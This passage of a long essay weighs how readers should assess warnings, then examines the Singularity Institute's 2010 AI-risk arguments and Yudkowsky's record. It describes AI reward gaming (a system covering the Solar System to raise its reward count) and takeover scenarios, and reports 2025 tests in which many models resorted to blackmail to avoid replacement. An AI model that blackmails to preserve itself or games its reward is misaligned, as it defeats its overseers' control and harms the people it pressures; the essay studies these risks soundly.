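Karnofsky also worried that if donors took estimates literally, charities would have an incentive to announce spectacular figures and withhold anything that might lower them. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that even honest estimates mislead people who always choose the highest. If ten charities all achieve nothing and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5.

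The most detailed reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, illustrates his point with a donor who is considering research into "metawidgets". The donor thinks the research has a 50 per cent chance of achieving 1 unit of good and a 1 in 10,000 chance of achieving 100, and that it will otherwise achieve nothing. An analyst, who gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three outcomes at random, reports 100. This report multiplies the odds of the 100-unit outcome by four, but raises the expected value only from 0.51 to about 0.54.

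But if the spectacular outcome were worth 100,000 and its prior probability were still one in 10,000, the same report would raise the expected value to about 40. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depends on probability falling faster than the stakes rise. His bell curve guarantees this by making an action ten standard deviations above average about 10²² times rarer than an average one. According to the reply, nobody knows enough to be so confident. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but thought a bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's, even on a logarithmic scale.

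The asteroid case is some evidence that exceptional opportunities do exist. According to the reply, projects costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Under its simple assumptions, each $10,000 saved an average of one life plus a ten-billionth of humanity's future. Aid at $1,000 per life would save ten people for the same money. The asteroid work would still be better for someone who values humanity's future at more than about ten times the lives of everyone now living. Craters and telescope observations provide evidence of these stakes that doesn't depend on trusting astronomers.

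Very small priors cause problems only when evidence cannot overcome them. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who claims he can save an enormous number of lives, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. If the prior is small enough to outweigh any number of lives he could promise to save, even the silhouette should not change anyone's mind. By contrast, a lottery ticket may have one chance in ten million of winning, but a newspaper report of the winning number is usually enough to convince its owner that it won.

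In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) tried a milder correction that has Pascal allow for his own mistakes about tiny probabilities. In one version, if Pascal estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², he should cut the expected value by a factor of 225. He would then refuse an offer whose expected value he first put at a hundred times what is in his wallet, but not one he put at a thousand times. When his estimate is surprisingly low, he should even raise it, so he accepts offers from the muggers who look least honest.

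None of these rules settles the theoretical problem, but readers can avoid most of the practical danger by estimating the stakes independently and insisting on evidence they can check. The mugger offers none, so a reader who examines his case is no more likely to reach a favourable verdict if he is honest than if he is lying. A 1 per cent chance that a dam will fail is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. Scott Alexander similarly defended people worried about AI in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), writing that they mostly agree that Pascal-style arguments are shaky and don't depend on them. He also doubted that anyone understands such risks well enough to tell a 10⁻¹⁷ reduction from one many orders of magnitude smaller, as those arguments require.

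### The collider in court

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider did offer an argument that could be checked. Before the collider started up near Geneva in 2008, they warned that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. The idea of the black holes came from theorists, who had shown in 2001 that the collider could produce them if space has extra dimensions. But very few outsiders could follow the dispute over whether such black holes would be harmless. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one attempt to stop the collider because the court lacked jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the danger.

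The law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge with jurisdiction should do in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). He found cost-benefit analysis little help. American tort law awards no damages for death itself, he noted, so the sudden end of the world might count as costing nothing. If judges refused to hear cases they couldn't follow, they would leave scientists outside the law. If they stopped every project they couldn't follow, frivolous objectors could halt anything sufficiently complicated. He proposed that courts examine the people and institutions behind the safety assurances, using four tests:

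1. Could the underlying theory be wrong? Johnson would give less weight to theories that are new or changing quickly. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2003 they were saying that any black holes would evaporate. A pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it the next year, and in 2008 the collider's defenders turned to the argument about old stars that Mangano co-wrote.
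2. Could the scientists have made mistakes? The star argument used eight white dwarfs, and a single paper supplied the observations for five of them. An earlier report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had put the risk of catastrophe below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the report, its authors revised the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable.
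3. Could honest people have neglected the danger? Johnson would have courts take testimony about whether staff kept doubts to themselves. He cites a safety talk at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, where the speaker asked who believed the black holes would be stable and joked that he was holding a laser. This is thin evidence of intimidation, but sworn testimony could supply better.
4. Could interests have influenced the assessment? Every author of the two main papers on the black-hole danger had ties to CERN. Johnson thought it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety review like that.

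He added that physicists with private doubts had little reason to speak up. They would be ridiculed if nothing happened, and they wouldn't live to benefit from being right if the Earth was destroyed. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Johnson thought the tests looked unpromising for CERN. He also thought the odds of disaster were very slight, and he left it to the courts to decide whether to stop the collider. It has since run for years without a disaster. Almost everyone, including Johnson, expected this, so it is little help in judging his proposal.

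His tests are better at showing that an assurance is weak than that a danger is real. Most large, safe projects also have loyal staff, sunk costs and few qualified outsiders. If 80 per cent of safe projects and 95 per cent of dangerous ones would fail the tests, a dangerous project is only about 1.2 times as likely to fail as a safe one. A judge who stopped the collider on that basis would have to stop most big science too. But failing the tests could be a good reason to pay for an independent review before switching the machine on, since a review costs far less than abandoning the project. A fair judge would also apply the tests to the objectors, who have reputations and theories of their own to protect.

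### Why somebody should still answer

Readers may learn from a source check that a claim is probably wrong without learning why. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander calls this kind of answer "an IOU for a reasonable explanation". He was replying to Chris Kavanagh, a critic of conspiracy theorists who had mocked him for writing 25,000 words on ivermectin. Alexander took Kavanagh to mean that evaluating the evidence at all was a mistake, because doing so suggested there might be something to say on both sides. He compared this position to fideism, the view that people should believe through faith rather than reasoning.

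About thirty studies had supported ivermectin, the first few reviews that pooled them found that it worked, and several countries adopted it. This contradicted a popular shortcut for dismissing the drug, which was that doctors would have adopted it if studies had supported it. Alexander eventually attributed the favourable results to a mixture of fraud, poor methods, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and perhaps parasitic worms, which ivermectin treats. He had guessed something like this beforehand, but somebody who had seen the favourable studies had no reason to accept a guess.

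He also thinks that many believers are undecided and will listen to an explanation, while insulting them makes them distrust experts on the next subject too. The chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories partly support this view. Readers also often can't use "trust the experts" to choose a side. Alexander had recently read one article claiming that a severe premenstrual disorder was a product of culture and another claiming that it wasn't. Each cited about five studies and blamed the opposing view on sexism.

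Not every reader needs to investigate every claim. With the stakes from the first example, a warning with a 0.4 per cent chance of being sound isn't worth reading for one person's benefit alone, since the expected benefit is about 6 and the cost is 10. If ten people would act on the verdict, each with the same gains and losses, one of them could read it for all ten, and the expected benefit would be about 57. Kavanagh may be right that attention can make a weak claim look respectable, but whoever reads it can reduce that risk by stating the verdict plainly at the top of their report.

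### A staged procedure

A reader can check most warnings briefly and study very few closely. Checking the source should take minutes and focus on what bears on the truth of the claim, such as whether the author had any way of knowing it, how they have answered critics, and whether anyone independent has looked into it. The reader should also roughly estimate the stakes without using the author's figures. If no plausible finding would change what the reader does, they can stop there.

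The reader next runs a short test of one central step, choosing a claim that the conclusion requires and that the reader is competent to judge. For the dam, the reader drives up to look for muddy water. Testing a side issue is a mistake, because sound warnings often contain errors that don't matter. In the example of 1,000 warnings, suppose the test costs 2 and rejects 60 per cent of the unsound warnings that passed the source check. The test is worth adding only if it keeps at least 96 per cent of the sound ones, because losing a sound warning costs thousands and skipping a reading saves 10.

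Readers should read a warning in full only if it passes the short test and their record suggests they can tell good arguments from bad. They should also read the best rebuttal, and decide in advance how convinced they would have to be to act. A reader who can't meet that standard should skip this stage and look for someone who can.

Outside review makes sense before any large commitment. Karnofsky's rule was "The more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require." After a favourable full reading by the skilled reader, the original warning has about a 4 per cent chance of being sound. Suppose the proposed action is now ten times as large, so that it gains 80,000 if the warning is sound and loses 1,000 if it is not. A review that costs 100, recognises 90 per cent of sound warnings and wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsound ones would raise the expected gain by about 500. The reviewers should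 know the field and have nothing to gain from either answer, and at least one should be assigned to argue the side the reader is inclined to reject.

Warnings that fail the source check may still be sound. In the example, four out of ten sound warnings failed it. It is worth recording why each one failed, and looking again if the author makes a prediction that comes true or a competent person with no stake in the matter takes up the case.

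## Testing the Singularity Institute's arguments directly

A reader in 2010 who wanted to read the Institute's warning in full had four main texts, all by Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is nearly as long as a book and describes how to design a benevolent AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes what a superhuman AI should do for humanity once somebody knows how to build one safely. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, circulated as a draft in 2006 and published as a book chapter in 2008, explains the danger most fully. "Value Is Fragile", a blog post from January 2009, is about how easily a future could lose whatever makes it worth having.

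Evaluating these texts directly means reading them as if they were anonymous, ignoring both a clever friend's praise and the author's lack of credentials.

None of the four sets out the whole argument in order. The argument is essentially the Institute's first five claims, from the possibility of superhuman machines to the value of Friendly AI research, which are easier to test as six steps. By 2010 some of these steps had much better support than others.

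### Machines can surpass people

In the chapter, Yudkowsky starts with the speed of the brain. He writes that the fastest observed neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that physics would allow a brain a million times faster, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

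A non-specialist could look up these figures in a textbook and check the multiplication. A simpler argument needs no figures. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so some arrangements of matter can think, and it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were the best one possible.

The argument doesn't address whether people can find a better arrangement, and physics permits many machines that nobody knows how to build. Speed also doesn't help with work that has to wait for the outside world, such as a drug trial. Yudkowsky responds by imagining a civilisation that is locked in a box and can act outside it only through very slow mechanical arms. Its people would put all their ingenuity into building faster arms. He suggests that a fast AI would do the same with machines the size of molecules, so his more dramatic scenarios depend on a technology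 that nobody had. The basic claim doesn't depend on that technology, and the Institute's informed critics mostly accepted the claim. One of them, Goertzel, was trying to build such an AI himself.

### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

People find this step hard to accept partly because every powerful mind they have met was human. Yudkowsky explains why humans are so alike with an example. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one organism in 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone already has. As a result, all humans share much the same emotions and can predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. This method fails with a mind that has a different origin. Artists wrongly gave insects human desires when they drew old science-fiction magazine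 covers of giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses.

None of this implies that an AI would be hostile. Yudkowsky warns against the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the reasoning that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. His examples include the arguments that we shouldn't build an AI because it could wipe out humanity, and that we should because it could cure diseases. Both arguments leave out what the AI would be trying to do.

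By 2010 a reader could test the claim that intelligence doesn't bring kindness against chess programs, which had become better than any human player without becoming kinder or crueller. But the argument doesn't show that what is true of possible minds will be true of the minds people actually build. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, but engineers don't pick designs at random and will throw out the ones that obviously misbehave. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel found it "reasonably plausible" that a randomly chosen mind would be unfriendly. He thought that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite.

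That doubt does not refute the step, which is only the claim that there is no guarantee. Some later sceptics also accepted it. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to name the statements he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought engineers could give machines good goals fairly directly. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more capable machines as their values. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard quotes Yudkowsky's objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well. The design would appear to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

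In the chapter, the mannequins became tiny smiley faces that fill the galaxy, and Yudkowsky added a story about tanks. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a note that the story might be apocryphal, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence for it.

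Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would hardly mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network.

The second complaint seems fair. The first is right about what a superintelligence would know, but Yudkowsky was worried about what it would pursue. If designers build an AI to get the highest score from a recogniser, it will look for whatever scores highest, even if it knows they would be appalled. The two men's disagreement therefore depends on whether a recogniser that is accurate on ordinary examples stays accurate on the unusual ones a powerful search would find. Neither had much evidence about that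 in 2010. Yudkowsky had good reason not to trust a design merely because it had behaved well in tests, but he hadn't shown that every learned goal would fail so absurdly.

### Most goals would be disastrous

Aaronson, in *Book Review*, quotes the best-known version of this step, that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you" but can find another use for your atoms. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of an AI that people reward by pressing a button. Once powerful enough, it may cover the Solar System with hardware to store an ever larger number representing its total reward. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's story about an AI that turns the Solar System into a computer to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. He was more hopeful in 2001, writing that everyone who hears the story can tell that this would be unfriendly,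 so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments might avoid the mistake.

"Value Is Fragile" makes a different claim, though readers often confuse the two. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, designers who leave out one thing that humans value could end up with a dull or pointless future, even if they get everything else right. Yudkowsky's example is boredom, without which minds might replay a single experience forever. This is a reason to think that a slightly wrong goal could waste the future, but it doesn't show that such a goal would kill anyone.

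Extinction requires an AI that nobody can stop and whose goal is open-ended, so that more matter and energy always help. A chess program has a goal, but it doesn't seize other computers to win more games. A careful reader in 2010 could have noticed that the alarming examples all involve maximising something without limit, and asked why an AI would have to work like that.

Goertzel objected to the idea that human values are fragile. He wrote that they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms, so he thought they were fairly robust. But people with human emotions made them change, so the changes are weak evidence of what would happen if something without such emotions were in charge.

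There was also a dispute about whether a much stronger AI would bother to attack. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, pointed out that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, care nothing for their welfare and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. It is easy to imagine people preferring a deal with mosquitoes, if mosquitoes could keep one. Aaronson instead used the example of woolly mammoths and moas, which humans did wipe out, largely as a by-product of wanting other things. People resemble moas more than mosquitoes here, since they are large, breed slowly and live on land that others could use.

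### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's main challenge was to the assumption that an advanced AI would pursue goals at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the driver. He described the difference as two sets of instructions that share their first line:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the existing data | The same |
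| Then | Show the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky argued that people should expect an AGI to work as a tool, or to be easily able to, because this is true of almost all software. He said they could use it to study how to make an agent safe, which might make all earlier work on Friendly AI unnecessary. The Institute was concentrating on agents, and he thought that if its work had any effect, it would make catastrophe more likely. He had often heard people cite a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro to show that an AI would have certain drives, but Omohundro had defined AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world.

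A reader in 2010 could have found the idea of an AI that only answers questions in Yudkowsky's post "Dreams of Friendliness". He argued that such an AI would still need goals to decide how to think, because it has to pick useful answers and knowledge out of a vast number of useless ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and it doesn't explain why searching for good answers must lead to a plan to change the world. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms and said they were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group.

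A defender has two better replies. The first is that if a tool recommends a plan too complicated for anyone to check, the people who carry it out are in much the same position as people who have switched on an agent. The second is that even if tools are safer, somebody may still build an agent because agents are more useful. Karnofsky anticipated the second reply. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent in a race for power would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the right protection would be security measures against such people. This is a good objection to the Institute's remedy, but in making it Karnofsky concedes that there is a danger.

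### Sudden and local self-improvement

The Institute's critics disputed the intelligence explosion more than any other step in its argument. Goertzel was already calling this disagreement the key division in 2003, according to an email that Hibbard quoted. Some people thought it reasonably likely that there would be a "hard takeoff", in which one AI system improves itself very fast after a radical insight, while others expected a gradual "soft takeoff".

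Yudkowsky's central analogy in the chapter is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942 by slowly and steadily adding layers of graphite and uranium. Just before the last layer, each splitting atom would have set off slightly less than one more on average. The last layer raised that number to slightly more than one, the threshold at which the reaction could sustain itself. He likewise compares an AI in which one improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006.

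A reader could check this with school mathematics. If each improvement triggers *k* more, and *k* is below one, a single improvement produces this many altogether:

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.9994, the process stops at a total of about 1,667, while with *k* at 1.0006 it never stops. But even then each round is only 0.06 per cent larger than the one before, so it takes about 1,155 rounds for their size to double. In a reactor, a round can take a small fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month of experiments, doubling would take 96 years. The analogy shows that an explosion is possible, but not whether it would be fast. That depends on how large *k* is, how long a round lasts, and whether *k* stays above one after the easy improvements have been made.

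Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that a fairly modest difference in brains, about three times the size of chimpanzees' with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, took humans from caves to skyscrapers. The example is suggestive, but humans had such brains for tens of thousands of years before they built skyscrapers. Much of the gain may have come from people passing on what they learned, and an AI could benefit from this shared knowledge without any sudden jump in its own abilities.

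He gives three reasons for assuming very large jumps: the assumption is conservative, it discourages people from building an AI they don't understand, and he thinks such jumps are probable. The first two can justify making the assumption as a precaution, but only the third bears on whether the jumps will happen.

The texts contain even less explanation of why one project would leave all the others behind. If a jump took days, the first project would win before its rivals could react, but if it took decades, they could copy it. In a 2008 debate later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that bursts of mutually reinforcing improvement usually run out quickly.

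Goertzel thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. Karnofsky developed a similar doubt into another of his main objections, that the Institute's scenario is much more specific than it looks. Computers already beat people at a steadily growing list of tasks, and he suggested that specialised tools might change the world so much before AGI arrived that earlier theories about it would be useless. Some of the Institute's work reminded him of "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He also noted that self-improving programs had not caused many explosions in capability so far, although someone who believes in thresholds wouldn't expect any until the threshold was reached.

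### It could come soon

The four texts contain little argument for this step. Yudkowsky mostly argues against being confident that AGI is far away. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later the reactor in Chicago was running. Yudkowsky also argues that as computers improve, people need less and less understanding to build an AI by brute force. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced intelligence through vast amounts of trial and error, without any understanding.

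Both points are sound, but they don't supply a date. A reader could have found other technologies, such as fusion power, that experts expected much too early, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI had a reputation for broken promises. (His own early forecasts also did badly, but that bears on judging the source.) In the chapter he declined to give a narrow range for how quickly an AI would improve. A reader who wanted a probability for the next 20 or 50 years would have had to look elsewhere or guess.

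His case for starting work early requires less than this. He cites a rule of thumb that outstanding work in a field takes at least about ten years of effort, and no course of study existed for Friendly AI. If preparing took 30 years, even a modest chance of AGI within 30 years would be a reason to begin, though the strength of that reason depends on how useful the preparation would be.

### Theory in advance would help

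In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky divides the problem into three parts. Designers must keep an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choose something good for it to do, and find a way to specify goals that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident. He calls the last the hard part and writes that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI.

The essay is mainly about choosing something good to do. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Somebody who hands him box A does what he asked, but doesn't give him what he would have wanted if he had known the facts. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. The AI would need stronger agreement to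 make something happen than to prevent something. If the wishes were too chaotic, it would stop safely.

A non-specialist could see that this describes a result, not a method. Yudkowsky says as much when he writes that the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces an account of what Fred would want. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

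Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that people's wishes would converge, and pointed out that if the AI shut itself down, nothing would stop somebody else from building a different one. He also attacked the Institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goal would never change. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove. Hibbard combined this with a controversial argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, and concluded that an AI built to fit such a proof would probably be less capable than humans. This objection is weak, because the existence of unprovable truths doesn't mean that a claim about an AI's goal is one of them, and engineers had already proved that chips with 155 million transistors worked correctly, as Yudkowsky noted in the chapter.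 Hibbard's complaint that the Institute had published no details of the plan was stronger.

Goertzel had deeper doubts about proving that an AGI would be friendly. He argued that a proof about a real machine depends on our understanding of physics, which may change, and needs an exact definition of friendliness, while human values are vague and always shifting. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. He noted that this plan looks sensible unless an artificial toddler might suddenly turn itself into a superintelligence. Whether theory has to come first therefore depends largely on whether takeoff would be sudden.

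In his remaining objection, Karnofsky considered an AGI that the Institute believed to be Friendly. He thought the chance of catastrophe would be over 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He quoted the computer scientist Wei Dai's comment that cryptography researchers keep proving systems secure and then finding that the proof, or the definition of security behind it, was wrong. Karnofsky wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

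His figure is a guess, as he more or less admitted, but his reasoning is good and counts against the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. It also makes the earlier steps more worrying, because if a hundred experts can't get an AI's goals right, a company in a hurry probably can't either.

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued that the Institute was making a fundamental error by neglecting politics. Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky's prediction in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe outcome more likely. Hibbard answered that his case for regulation rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without it. Neither point settles the question, since a serious danger doesn't make any particular law effective, and one person's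 failure to draft a law doesn't show that nobody can. But a reader comparing remedies in 2010 would have found the Institute's about as unfinished as Hibbard's.

At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky calls the objection that it was too early for such work "worth worrying about". He predicts that a sudden hundred million dollars would mostly attract scientists with no real interest in the problem, and wants long grants for a few promising young researchers instead. He also correctly observes that being unable to make progress on a danger doesn't make it go away. But donors needed some reason to think that theory written before the machines existed would apply to those machines, and the four texts don't give much of one.

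### A castle in the air

In 2010, Alexander Kruel, a German reader of LessWrong who donated to the Institute, objected on the site to the reasoning as a whole. He wrote that he could follow many of the arguments, but they seemed to support only one another, which in German he would call a castle in the air. He asked what data the probabilities were based on, and how the Institute allowed for possibilities such as AI being harmless without advanced nanotechnology, or superhuman AI following human-level AI only slowly.

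Yudkowsky replied that supporters should multiply the value of each option by the probability that the claims behind it are true, and fund the option with the highest result. That is a way to use probabilities, but Kruel was asking where they came from. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can run an experiment on destroying the world, so people have to rely on logic and known physics. That is fair, and physics and biology do supply outside evidence for some of the steps.

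Kruel's description fits the claim of a sudden, local takeoff much better than the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Judging the whole argument at once hides that difference. Suppose a reader in 2010 thinks it 95 per cent likely that machines will eventually far surpass people, 95 per cent likely that good goals won't come automatically, and 60 per cent likely that a much stronger AI with the wrong goals would be disastrous if nobody corrected it in time. Multiplied together, these come to 54 per cent. The reader also gives a sudden jump a 25 per cent chance and assumes it would leave no time for corrections. If progress is gradual, the reader expects people to fail to correct the goals one time in five. The overall chance of disaster is then about 22 per cent, and the table shows how it changes if the reader changes one opinion.

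| New opinion | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| A sudden jump is impossible | 11% |
| A sudden jump is certain | 54% |
| Uncorrected wrong goals are disastrous only 20 per cent of the time | 7% |
| Intelligence always brings good goals | 0% |

On these figures, completely refuting the intelligence explosion would halve the risk to 11 per cent, which is still alarming. Proving that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals would hardly change the estimate, because the reader was already almost sure of it. None of the figures in the table depends on whether theory written in advance would help, so a reader could think the danger is real and the Institute's research is useless.

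### What has happened since

Machines have since surpassed people at many intellectual tasks, including difficult mathematics and programming, within the "coming decades" the Institute spoke of. The first step now looks even stronger, and the claim that it could come soon looks much better supported than it could have been by the four texts alone.

AI has developed differently from how Yudkowsky expected. He called it an "extremely questionable assumption" that large computers would be what made AI possible, and wrote that only missing knowledge separated us from the risky regime, not the lack of a large visible installation. Today's leading models are neural networks trained in enormous data centres, on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This weakens the picture of a small project that suddenly leaves everyone behind, but it supports his fear that growing computing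 power would let people build AI without understanding it.

AI progress has been fast but fairly steady. In March 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That looks more like Goertzel's gradual path than like a reactor crossing its threshold. It doesn't rule out a later jump, particularly now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

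Karnofsky was right that capable AI could start out as a tool, but his suggestion that AGI would by default stay one has held up poorly. The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions. Companies soon sold agents that write software, browse the web and send email for their users, because people wanted the work done and not just described.

Hibbard was right that capable machines would recognise human expressions and understand what people want. In 2004 he proposed that people's approval should teach a machine what to value, and that those values should then shape its behaviour. This resembles the way companies now train models on human feedback. Such training works well enough for everyday use, which counts against picturing an AI as a mind drawn at random, but it isn't reliable. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported tests of 16 leading models in invented office scenarios.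 Many of the models resorted to blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve an assigned goal, and some did so after noting in their reasoning that it was unethical. The scenarios were contrived, and the researchers knew of no such case in real use, but the results show the gap between knowing and caring that Yudkowsky had described.

His theoretical programme has fared worst. Developers have no mathematical proof that a model's goals are safe, and they don't calculate humanity's extrapolated wishes. They train models, test them and fix the problems they find, roughly as Goertzel recommended, while the models keep getting more capable.

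## Judging the Singularity Institute by its record and conduct

A reader in 2010 who couldn't follow these arguments could still look into the people making them. Yudkowsky was the natural person to check, because he wrote all four main texts and had a long public record going back to his teens.

### Credentials and claims of importance

Yudkowsky had no degree. He had published most of his work himself, on blogs or the Institute's website, and had coined many of his central terms. These facts are only weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since hardly anyone taught or studied the goals of superhuman machines. They are better evidence about whether he could do the research, because he had mostly worked without the supervisors and referees who catch a beginner's mistakes. The coined terms are a smaller problem because he usually explained them, sometimes at length.

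Eliezer Yudkowsky's statements about his own importance look worse. In one, he said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, a colleague, would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up, but Yudkowsky knew of nobody at the time who could replace him. Most founders don't describe their succession plans in terms of the planet's safety, although every small charity needs such a plan and very few people were working on Friendly AI.

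Yudkowsky was also certain of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong reader who had called the Institute's reasoning a castle in the air, used many-worlds as an example of an idea too uncertain to build on. Yudkowsky replied that it was "nailed down with shocking solidity". He may be right, but he had the same evidence as the physicists who disagree, and they know far more physics. This suggests that argument alone could make him extremely confident, which is a reason to discount his confidence about AI, but not his arguments.

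### Forecasts that failed

A track record is usually better evidence than manners, and Yudkowsky already had one in 2010, though a reader would have had to dig for it. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, later did the digging. He wanted to persuade people worried about AI to give Yudkowsky's estimates less weight. Three of his examples date from before 2002:

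- **Nanotechnology.** In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, was then suggesting 2013. Yudkowsky thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so he wanted superhuman AI to come first.
- **The Institute's own AI.** In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The same passage called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding.
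- **Flare.** This was a programming language that the Institute sponsored in 2001 for building AI. Its documentation promised solutions to problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

By 2003 the Institute expected to work in Java, an ordinary programming language, according to a page Yudkowsky wrote for people who hoped to join the project. On the same page, he said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, reports that a machine-learning researcher thought the page was clearly written by a crank. Kaufman himself first took it for a parody. When he asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted to retract the page, Yudkowsky said he saw it more as a scientist sees an old paper with outdated conclusions.

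Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely look better. How he chose them greatly affects how strong they are as evidence. Suppose a careful forecaster's dramatic predictions come true 30 per cent of the time, and a reckless forecaster's 5 per cent. If Yudkowsky had made only two such predictions and both had failed, someone who started at even odds should think it about 65 per cent likely that he was reckless. If he had made 20 and a critic had picked out two failures, they would be almost no evidence of recklessness, because even a careful forecaster would nearly always have at least two in 20.

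The real case is probably closer to the first, because by Garfinkel's account the fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Institute, not a stray remark from a long list. He conceded that it might be unfair to hold an essay Yudkowsky wrote at 20 against him, but thought it relevant because Yudkowsky believed then, as he did later, that a new technology was about to kill everyone, and few other people were nearly as sure.

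In 2010 the nanotechnology forecast was visibly failing. The AI forecast still had ten years left, although its most likely dates had passed. Garfinkel's other examples were mostly disputed arguments that nobody could yet have shown to be right or wrong, such as Yudkowsky's confident claim that AI would not need much computing power.

### The deleted post

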